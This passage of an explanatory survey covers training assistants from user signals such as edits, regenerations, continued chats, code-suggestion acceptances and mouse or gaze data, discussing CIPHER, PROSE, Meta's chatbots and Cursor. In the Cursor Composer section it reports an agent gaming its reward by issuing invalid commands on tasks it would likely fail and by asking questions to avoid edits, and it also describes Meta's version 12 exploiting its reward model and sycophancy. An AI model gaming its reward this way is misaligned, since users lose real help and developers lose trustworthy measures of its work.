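Imitation and DPO were also combined in two ways. The early ensemble trains one model on the DPO objective plus a weighted imitation objective. The late ensemble keeps three trained models (imitation, DPO and the early ensemble) and, in each test round, uses the one with the lowest average edit cost so far, after an adjustment that favors models used less often.

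| Mean edit cost (lower is better) | Summaries, trained on strong users | Summaries, trained on weak users | Emails, trained on strong users | Emails, trained on weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

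As the theory predicts, imitation nearly halved the amount of editing that summaries needed after training on strong users' edits, but barely reduced it after training on weak users' edits. For emails, DPO worked equally well with both kinds of user and outperformed imitation in each case.

The summaries are weaker evidence for DPO. Its advantage over imitation with weak users (0.83 against 0.93) is smaller than the variation in imitation's results across seeds (0.19). When the researchers replaced the test user with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for imitation.

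The theory does not explain why training with DPO on data from strong users made summaries worse than no training at all. A cost above 1 is possible only when the final text is longer than the draft, so some of these summaries must have needed a lot of added text. DPO and the early ensemble also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the repetition before measuring the cost.

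The early ensemble was by far the best method for summaries. For emails, however, it gained almost nothing from weak users' edits, although DPO alone did well on them. The late ensemble was never the best method, but it avoided the worst failures. Misra and colleagues found that, in its worst setting, each ensemble fell 0.16 behind the best method, while imitation fell 0.58 behind and DPO 0.87. The late ensemble has only 200 rounds to find the right model, and for emails with strong users it did no better than the worst of its three candidates.

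### How real edits depart from the theory

Simulated users made all the edits in that experiment. They never got tired, and the assistant could work out their preferences from the type of article. The balance equation is less plausible for human users.

A user who is satisfied with "good enough" will leave both an acceptable draft and an excellent one unedited. Both drafts then have an edit cost of zero, and the log contains no pair that compares them, so the developer can't tell from any of the three signals which is better.

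Tiredness does less damage if it reduces all edits equally. When users make every kind of change half as often, the ratio in the balance equation stays the same, although imitation still suffers because fewer edits reach the best text. But deleting a sentence takes less effort than writing one. If users like emails equally well with and without a pleasantry, they might still delete it from 20% of the drafts that have one and add one to only 2% of the drafts that don't. Under the balance equation, the best policy would then be ten times as likely to leave the pleasantry out, and a model trained on the pairs would wrongly learn that users dislike pleasantries.

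Other users are more consistent than the equation allows. If nobody ever puts the pleasantry back, the ratio has a zero in the denominator, and no finite difference in edit cost can match it. DPO then has no natural stopping point, because its objective keeps improving as the gap between the two texts' log-probabilities widens. Berger and colleagues therefore used a variant called IPO, which aims for a fixed gap.

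Their experiment also shows what happens without coverage. The model they trained could already translate into German, and IPO alone worked about as well as imitation. It was poor at Russian and often translated its instructions instead of the text. IPO alone raised its Russian score on an automatic quality measure from 65 to 73, while imitation raised it to 94. Training on pairs changes how likely two texts are relative to each other, and both can remain very unlikely. The best results in both languages came from imitation followed by a combined objective like that of the early ensemble.

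Edits also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where a stronger model had replaced the older systems whose output human translators had corrected. The translators had repaired the old drafts rather than starting again, so their versions were often worse overall than the new model's translations, though better in style. For English–Hindi, imitation raised the share of translations that passed seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points, while DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the noise.

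Their own method makes both the old draft and its correction less likely, especially the draft, while keeping the new model close to its own translations. It gained 14.9 points, and professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8, although accuracy fell slightly. The corrections contained useful information, but DPO could not extract it when another system had written the drafts.

People also edit for reasons the model has no access to. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that coactive learning assumes the learner has access to every feature behind the user's improvement. The balance equation has the same limitation, because q depends only on the context and the draft. A doctor may add a test result that arrived after the assistant wrote the note. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient visits documented with an AI tool and estimate that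 over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one change unsupported by what the model had seen.

To test how training on such edits affects models, the researchers had GPT-5.5 revise AI-written hospital summaries to match the ones clinicians had written. Three models trained to imitate the revised summaries included more of what clinicians consider important, but they also made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

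The filter is itself a language model, and for one of the three models, its judgments of whether an edit had support matched clinicians' judgments in about 78% of cases. Jeong and colleagues tested only imitation, but DPO would face the same problem, because the unsupported test result appears in the preferred text and not in the rejected text.

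## Describing a user's preferences in words from their edits

A developer can also learn from edits without changing the model's weights. A language model reads a user's edits and writes a short description of what the user seems to want, which the developer adds to the assistant's prompt next time. Gao and colleagues call this framework PRELUDE. They assume that a latent preference drives all of a user's edits, that words such as "bullet points, brief" can express it, and that responses from an assistant given that preference would need the fewest edits. The goal is to keep the total amount of editing low over a series of requests.

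A practical argument against fine-tuning a model for each user is that an assistant with millions of users would need millions of adjusted models, and each adjustment could undo safety properties that the developer had tested for in the original.

### How CIPHER works

CIPHER is their algorithm for doing this. It keeps a history in which each past context (the request and any material that came with it) has a description of the user's preferences attached. When a new context x arrives, CIPHER goes through these steps:

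1. It converts x into a list of numbers, φ(x), and finds the k past contexts most similar to it. The measure is cosine similarity, φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ × ‖φ(x′)‖), which is highest when two lists point in the same direction.
2. It asks the language model to merge the k attached descriptions into one description, f, that keeps the most common preferences.
3. It writes a draft with f in the prompt.
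4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER computes the edit cost c, here the plain number of token changes.
5. If c is above a threshold δ, it shows the model both versions and asks what they reveal about the user's general preferences. The answer becomes the new description. If c is at or below δ, the new description is simply f.
6. It adds φ(x) and the new description to the history.

Step 5 keeps the old description, f, after a small edit because a draft that needed almost no changes suggests that f was right. If the model had to infer a preference from the difference between two nearly identical texts, it would output that the user has no preference, even though the draft had already satisfied one.

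An invented user likes emails to friends to be informal and short, with no closing. In this example, k and δ are both 5. In the first round, the user supplies notes about a quarrel with a flatmate. The history is empty, so the assistant writes a stiff email that ends in "Best regards". The user cuts most of it, giving an edit distance of 48. The model generates "informal, short, no closing" as an explanation of the edit, and CIPHER stores this with the notes.

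In the second round, the notes are about a car that broke down. CIPHER retrieves its only entry and writes a short, casual email. The user replaces "garage" with "mechanic", an edit distance of 1, so CIPHER stores "informal, short, no closing" again.

### The 2024 evaluation

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. As in the later experiment by Misra and colleagues, the user had a hidden list of preferences for each type of text. There were five types of document to summarize and four types of email. Before each edit, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the draft already fit the list, because otherwise it rewrote even drafts that did. They ran each task for 200 rounds with each of three random seeds.

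| Method (best version of each) | Tokens changed per summary | Tokens changed per email |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One description from the first five rounds | 326 | 123 |
| One description, updated from all past edits | 290 | 134 |
| Similar past edits pasted into the prompt | 193 | 155 |
| The same, with the model told to infer preferences first | 204 | 121 |
| CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
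| The user's true preferences in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. The reduction for summaries was only 37% of what using the true preferences would have achieved. Using a single description of preferences for all occasions made summaries worse than they were with no learning, probably because it pushed every summary toward a style that suited only some of them. The share of drafts that the user left unedited rose only a little, so most of the reduction came from smaller edits.

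The researchers also checked whether each inferred description was closer to the true preferences for that kind of document than to those for any other kind. Versions of CIPHER passed this test 48% to 57% of the time for summaries, where chance is 20%, and 36% to 49% of the time for emails, where chance is 25%. The version whose emails needed the least editing had the least accurate descriptions of email preferences, so a small amount of editing doesn't show that CIPHER has inferred the user's preferences correctly.

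When CIPHER looked up similar past contexts, it found the right kind of document 66% to 82% of the time for summaries but only 25% to 27% of the time for emails, about the same as choosing at random. The large reduction in editing on emails therefore can't come from recognizing the kind of email being written. The low retrieval accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the email descriptions, because retrieval is the only way information about the kind of email can get into them.

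Three people also edited a mix of 20 summaries. On average, they made 211 token changes to CIPHER's summaries and 98 to those written with the true preferences. However, the researchers told them which preferences to apply, so they were more like hired annotators than people editing text they had asked for.

### What later methods improved

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested how well edit distance in PRELUDE reflects the quality of a preference description. They gave assistants different subsets of the true preferences and found a correlation of only −0.43 between accuracy and edit distance. Even with identical preferences in the prompt, edit distance varied a lot between drafts. Some of PRELUDE's preferences, such as "clear", also describe what a language model does anyway.

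PROSE tests a description of the user's preferences before storing it. The model writes a text from the current description, compares it with the user's text, revises the description and tries again, up to five times. PROSE then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts in place of a person) rates how strongly the user's earlier texts support each part, from −2 to +2. PROSE drops the parts whose average rating is too low.

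PROSE's texts scored 73 and CIPHER's scored 40 on a scale where 0 means no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 means full knowledge. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues rewrote the prompts of a CIPHER-like method and changed nothing else, it scored 61. Better prompt wording therefore accounts for 21 of the 33 points between the two methods. Checking the parts of the description against earlier texts added less than two points.

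Pasting the user's own texts into the prompt without a description scored 84, and combining them with PROSE scored 88. With GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, PROSE alone did slightly better than the pasted texts. Descriptions used about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the pasted texts.

PROSE learns from texts that users write from scratch, so these results aren't evidence about learning from edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose not to use edits. They argue that a draft influences the person who edits it, and that a draft left unedited could be either good or excellent. The drawback is that users first have to write without help, which is the work that most people want an assistant to take over.

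### Reading and correcting a description

A description of a user's preferences is a few words of ordinary text, so the user can read and fix it, which they can't do with the weights of a model fine-tuned on the same edits. This only helps if users can recognize a correct description of themselves.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with choices instead of edits. In one experiment, 450 people made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and in a second, 449 people chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their tastes, for example that they love emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength. The researchers then predicted choices they had held back, both with and without these corrections, and compared the predictions.

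| Kind of correction | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 (no reliable change) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Participants' corrections improved the model's predictions in three of the four cases, and most when the model had seen few choices. Participants preferred the corrected profile in all four cases, including the one where predictions did not improve. Users may therefore approve a description of their taste just because they like how it sounds.

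People can also be wrong about what influences their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI draft, but it had little influence on their behavior, and the effort of composing the message mattered more. Systems designed around what people said did worse than systems that ignored it. A developer who lets users correct a description of their preferences should therefore keep testing the description against what they do later.

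### One edit, many descriptions

When a user deletes "I hope this email finds you well", they may want shorter emails, dislike clichés, or have spoken to the recipient an hour ago. CIPHER stores whichever explanation the model writes down. In Gao and colleagues' analysis of failed summaries, inferring preferences from edits was the most common source of error. The model often missed that the user wanted short texts, or wanted the story told in the second person, even when this was clear from the edits.

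CIPHER's prompts probably make this worse. They call for a short phrase and include the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used", which favors generic answers. Merging the retrieved descriptions then removes more detail. When some specified "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged version often left out "second-person".

The email assistant *DoubleAgents* (2025) handles the ambiguity by recording less. Its prompt tells the model to skip edits to content, such as a changed date, and to note what the user changed and when, without inferring motives. A typical note records that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first writing to Jack about available dates. Someone still has to decide what the notes imply for the next email, but by then there may be several to compare.

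Some preferences may be impossible to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models that predict human judgments from written criteria with models that learn from the texts directly. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. These are tastes that groups share, such as which papers win prizes, and a single person's taste could be easier or harder to describe. The study also found that the more weight a model gave to written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference it lost. An assistant that closely follows a description of a user's preferences might similarly lose those the description doesn't capture.

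### The right preference on the wrong occasion

Suppose the user from the earlier example has to send a progress report to a manager. CIPHER has only two entries, so it retrieves both and drafts a breezy email with no closing. If the user rewrites the draft, the history gains a third entry that describes a formal style. But the merging step keeps the most common preferences, so the next time a report is due, entries from emails to friends can outnumber the formal one and override it unless retrieval excludes them.

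*TellOnce* (2026) turns 123 records of users correcting coding agents into 47 rules, each with information about its scope and when it applies, and retrieves up to five for a new task. The scope is also a guess, though, because a single correction rarely shows how far a rule should extend.

The opposite approach puts the same description into every prompt. *Leto* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, keeps a short user profile written without looking at the current request. In a test of whether agents follow preferences that users stated earlier, the relevant preference reached the prompt in 84% of cases, compared with 12% to 69% for other memory systems. The agent then followed it 64% of the time, compared with 32% to 56% for the others. When the prompt included the full conversation history instead, the preference was always there, but the agent followed it in only 3.3% of cases.

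A fixed profile therefore ensures that preferences reach the prompt, and a short one is easier to follow than a long history. But the manager would still get the breezy email, because "no closing" would be in the prompt for every message. *Leto*'s figures come from preferences that users stated outright, so an assistant that has to infer them from edits would probably do worse.

### Real people edit less than simulated ones

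Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with 30 people and with GPT-4o as a simulated user. Both had to make summaries suitable for an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One assistant used the last five edits as examples, another kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third learned nothing.

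With simulated users, both learning methods beat the third assistant after a single edit and then stopped improving. With human users, the method that used examples brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The running list did bring a significant improvement, but everyone in that group had mostly deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result. In one case the model wrote an accurate note that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but later summaries were no shorter because the note didn't include lengths.

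The experiment shows that simulated users are easier to learn from than people. It can't show that CIPHER fails with people, because the human groups had only 8 to 13 members each and the methods lacked CIPHER's retrieval step. GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. People's ratings of how suitable a summary was correlated only weakly with how much they changed it (−0.32).

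After removing participants who had rushed, Gröner and Chiou had 46 left, 16 of whom had not edited the first summary at all. They excluded those 16 too, assuming that the first summary always needed editing because the assistant had not yet learned anything. A company reading the same log would have counted those 16 people as satisfied users.

### Making a draft sound like yourself

People might edit more carefully when the text is personal. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 participants each choose six writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Participants wrote some of the pieces alone. For the others, they gave the details to OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote a draft, and then spent at least two minutes making it sound like themselves.

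The researchers measured style with a model that places texts by the same author close together. They also used an AI-text detector and asked participants how well each text matched their own style.

Editing partly worked, moving the drafts toward the participants' unaided writing by 0.55 standard deviations and away from AI-written text by 0.41. The drafts also moved more toward each participant's own style than toward other participants' styles. For example, one person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", while others added clichés that someone else might have cut.

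Even so, the edited texts remained much closer to AI-written text than to their editors' unaided writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. They were also more similar to other people's edited texts than to their own editor's unaided writing. Yet the participants rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations), and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft in future when style mattered.

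Baumler and colleagues point out that the style model may respond to features that people don't consider part of their style. The unaided texts also came from different tasks, which may make the gap look larger than it is. Participants didn't send the vows or apologies to anyone. Overall, their ratings of their edited texts correlated only weakly with the model's measurements (0.24).

The participants may have left the remaining AI style in because they didn't care about it, which would be a reasonable choice. They may also have failed to notice it, in which case they might have removed it had someone pointed it out, and the final text may not reflect what they would have chosen. The log is identical in both cases. The words a user deletes or replaces are fairly good evidence of what they didn't want, but the words they leave are weak evidence of approval, because people also leave what they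 overlook, tolerate or have no time to fix.

This is a particular problem for CIPHER, which stores the current description again whenever a user makes few changes to a draft. The extra copy counts as support in later merges, so a mediocre description can become established because the user tolerated its results. The draft may also have changed what the user wanted to write, which makes their acceptance even harder to interpret.

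### What words add to choices

Designers of recommendation systems similarly choose between recording what people do and describing what they like. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared three ways of representing a user's preferences: a table of the items each user had interacted with, a free-form text profile of what the user likes, and a short list of features that a language model had extracted from the profile.

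For users with little history, predicting from the text worked substantially better than collaborative filtering, the standard method, which recommends what people with similar histories chose. The text remained competitive as histories grew. Cruz and colleagues explain that people form preferences about the features of items, but an interaction records only the item. Someone who watches one slow, melancholy film might have wanted the pace, the mood or the lead actor, and a written description can specify which. The extracted features kept most of the text's predictive power, but combining all three representations worked best, so the record of choices contained information that the text lacked.

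A description that CIPHER infers contains no new information about the user until they read and correct it, because the model derives it from the user's edits and its general knowledge of what people tend to like. The edits may also hold details that the description lost, which would explain why pasted writing samples did so well against PROSE. A developer with room in the prompt is better off keeping both the edits and the description.

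## Regenerations, acceptances and continued chats as reward signals

An edit shows which words the user changed, but a regeneration, an accepted suggestion or another message in a chat shows only that the user did something. A developer can't extract a model answer or a stated preference from that action alone, but can learn which responses tend to lead to it and train the assistant to produce more or fewer of them.

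### From a logged action to a reward

For each response y in context x, the developer logs a number s, which is 1 if the user took a certain action afterward and 0 if they didn't. A user signal model, which predicts a user action from the conversation, then learns from these entries. It gives each response a score u(x, y), and training minimizes:

−[ s × log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) × log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

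As in the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid function σ converts a score into a probability. If the model predicts an 80% chance that the user will reply, the cross-entropy loss is 0.22 when they do and 1.61 when they don't. Training minimizes the average loss, which moves the predictions toward the rate at which people reply. Even a perfect user signal model would predict only what users do, and the developer has to assume that this behavior is some evidence of the response's quality.

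The developer can use the score to rank several candidate responses from the assistant, then send the highest-scoring one to the user or add it to the data for supervised fine-tuning. The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Ranking limits the damage from a bad score. If the assistant writes four candidates and the developer keeps one, no response can become more than four times as likely as before, because it must first appear among the four. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so only the drift penalty limits how much more likely a response can become.

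### Why a regeneration makes a doubtful preference pair

After a regeneration, the log contains two responses to one prompt. They resemble a preference pair with the second response as the winner, except that the user never compared them side by side, as a hired annotator would. The user asked for the second response after reading only the first. If they then continue with the second, they may like it better, or they may have stopped trying to get a better one.

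The invented rates used earlier for regenerations illustrate how noisy the labels can be. With ordinary requests, a regenerated response had a 0.60 probability of being defective, and any new response has a 0.20 probability. If the second response is an independent draw, the first is defective and the second is fine in 48% of pairs, so the label is right. In 8%, the first is fine and the second is defective, so the label is wrong. In the remaining 44%, both are fine or both are defective, and the label is little better than a guess. For the fiction writers who regenerate out of curiosity, the label is right in 18% of pairs and wrong in 15%, so it provides almost no useful signal.

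The quality of the two responses is also unlikely to be independent, because a model that answers a prompt badly once will often do so again. The second response may also come from a different model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a retry menu that lets users regenerate a response with a slower reasoning model. A user who picks that option expects a better answer before seeing it, and a preference pair built from the click compares two models as well as two texts.

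A more cautious developer can treat a click on the regenerate button as a negative label for the first response and leave the second one unlabeled until the user does something with it.

### Chai's retries and longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its researchers, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried three ways of labeling a response as engaging:

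- the user sent at least K more messages after it (with K = 1, any reply counts);
- the user did not regenerate it;
- the user gave it a high star rating when the app asked for one.

They trained reward models on data from a set of 50 million partial conversations. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies, four in the early experiments, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own weights didn't change.

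In live tests, the best version of the chatbot with a reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%, compared with the same chatbot without one. A small reward model trained on 24 million logged responses lengthened conversations by about 50%, and the gains were still growing with more training data.

Labels from retries helped much less than labels from continued chats. But the comparison favors the continuation labels, because the researchers measured success by conversation length, which those labels reward. Retention is a fairer test because the reward models were not trained to predict it directly, but people may come back because they enjoyed the app or because they have formed a habit they would rather not have.

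Continuing to chat is a plausible sign of success for an entertainment product. But an office assistant trained on Chai's labels would earn more reward by leaving out something the user would then have to ask for.

### How Meta trained its user signal models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of user signal models. It covers Meta's social chatbots, which let people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper describes 15 versions of the underlying model, built on Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. The public had access to the last eight.

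For each version, Meta collected recent conversations, trained reward models on them, and used the reward models to improve the chatbot with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Meta then compared the new version with the one in production in a seven-day test on live users. It measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly users engaged over the week, and engagement depth, which is the total activity of those who engaged at all.

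The main reward came from hired annotators, who read conversations or took part in them and chose the more engaging of two responses. Nie and colleagues preferred this source because they could control the quality of the annotations, whereas user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

The user signal models came second, and most were binary classifiers trained with the formula above. Meta tried five signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, reacting with a thumbs-up, reacting with a thumbs-down, and writing explicit feedback. Only the models for continuing and for thumbs-up performed reliably enough to keep. Under the ten-minute limit, a user who returns after fifteen minutes counts as having left.

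In a small study, the scores for predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up correlated strongly with those of the preference reward model. All three gave similar win rates between versions and trended upward from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 was the one that failed with real users, so an upward trend in all three scores did not guarantee progress, even though they drew on evidence from both annotators and users.

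### What went wrong with version 12

Before each release, Meta calculated how often the preference reward model favored the new version's response over the old one's. It did this separately for prompts from users and for internal prompts, which came from conversations with contractors, researchers and content specialists.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
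|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user prompts and the lowest on internal ones. With live users, breadth did not measurably change and depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points). Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had led the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They attribute this to the preference reward model and do not say that the user signal models caused it.

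Nie and colleagues concluded from the failure that the win rate should stay below 65% and that a large gap between the win rates on user prompts and internal prompts is a warning. The table supports the second rule better. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% and were among the most successful. This also contradicts the paper's statement that every version after 12 stayed within the limit. Only the failed version combined a very high win rate on user prompts with a rate below 50% on internal ones. But with one failure in eight releases, that pattern could easily be a coincidence.

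### Four biases, and why Meta only ranks with these scores

Nie and colleagues decided that user signal models are unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Besides the failure of version 12, they cite four biases:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the concrete answer it leads to, so the model learns to favor long answers over questions.
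- **Ending bias.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The model gives credit to the pleasantries. Nie and colleagues connect this with the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update to GPT-4o in 2025.
- **Uneven label ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the response.
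- **Confounding context.** The model pays too much attention to how happy the user already seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest response.

Meta therefore uses these scores only as an extra input when it ranks candidate responses for supervised fine-tuning. The chatbot writes several responses to a logged prompt, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough.

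Ranking reduces some of these biases more than others. All candidates for a prompt share the same conversation type and earlier turns, so a bonus for romantic role-play or for a cheerful user mostly cancels out. The preference for long answers and friendly sign-offs doesn't cancel, because these are features of the response itself. Choosing from a handful of candidates limits how far one round can push the chatbot toward such responses, but the effect can add up over repeated rounds.

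Nie and colleagues report no live test that isolates the effect of the user signal models, so the models' contribution to the growth in engagement is unknown. They favor ranking over reinforcement learning because of the biases they observed and one failure, which had a different main cause. They call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

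Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses reinforcement learning to train its Tab model directly on user actions. The model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. It handles over 400 million requests a day, enough for Cursor to reward it for each accepted suggestion without training a separate model to predict acceptance.

In a 2025 post, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is:

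0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model maximizes its reward by making no suggestion whenever acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion. Without this adjustment, a model could get a high reward by suggesting only closing brackets that users were about to type.

The training method, a policy gradient, lets the model vary its behavior and then makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. Its calculations are valid only for suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

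The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), assuming users worked as much as before. Programmers benefited from fewer interruptions, but this isn't evidence of better code. For example, if users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

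A rejection also covers many kinds of behavior. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection when the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. That rule counts a suggestion as rejected even if the programmer is still thinking or types out the suggested code by hand.

### How Cursor's agent gamed its reward

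*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system at Cursor for Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor turns users' reactions to each version into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of coding tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

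In a live comparison published by Cursor, the share of the agent's edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner. Whether an edit persists is a better signal than whether the user accepts it, because the programmer has had time to find out whether the edit works. The gains are small, and Cursor gave no margins of error. Faster responses may also account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

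During training, the agent twice learned to raise its reward without helping the user. In one case, Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the second case, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't be penalized for code it never wrote. The share of responses that contained edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up model had the opposite problem and undervalued clarifying questions. In both systems, a question's score depended on how the developer assigned credit for it, whether or not users found it useful.

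Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users have work to do and will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but that condition is in doubt. Both cases of gaming they describe showed up in simple counts of broken commands and edits. But a programmer who can't tell that an edit introduced a security flaw will keep the edit, and the log will record a success.

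### Learning from users who switch models

A user's choice of model can also serve as a label. ChatGPT's GPT-5 system, released in August 2025, had a router that sent each prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists what the router learned from: "when users switch models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness."

If a user gets a quick answer and then switches to the reasoning model, the router may have underestimated how hard the question was. A switch from the reasoning model to the faster one suggests that the answer wasn't worth the wait. But users may switch models, or regenerate an answer, just out of curiosity, and those who don't notice that an answer is shallow won't switch. Of the signals OpenAI listed, only measured correctness doesn't depend on users noticing a poor answer. OpenAI did not publish how much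 weight each signal had or what difference the training made.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, making the fast model their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives cost as the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report in which a source blamed the router for a drop in daily active users, because reasoning models are slow. Both explanations could be true. In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching for paying users into a settings menu.

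OpenAI also shortened the reasoning model's standard thinking time in January 2026, saying it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It describes such changes as a balance between speed and quality. Users can judge only speed well, because they notice the wait but may never discover an error that more thinking would have prevented.

### Mouse movements and eye movements

Most users leave no reaction to a response, but they still have to read it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether the way users read a response reveals what they think of it. The study covers 1,336 question-answering tasks by 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. The researchers excluded another 24 workers for poor data or careless work.

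Each worker picked a topic from a list, asked at least three questions about it and rated the answers. In 695 of the tasks, workers saw answers from two language models side by side and chose the better one. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

Reward models that saw only the text predicted the workers' choices with about 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. A model that used mouse and gaze data, such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far they read, reached 64%. Workers generally spent longer on the answer they preferred and read more of it. Mouse data was more informative than webcam data, partly because workers had to move the mouse to scroll through long answers.

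The 64% accuracy is probably too high. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test answers influenced the selection. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. On 695 comparisons, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of almost two percentage points, so a six-point advantage is suggestive but not conclusive.

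The researchers also used the predictions to train eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10, and the table shows how much training on each set of labels improved the scores over supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy at predicting workers' choices | Improvement in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
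| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| The workers' own stated choices | – | 0.11 |

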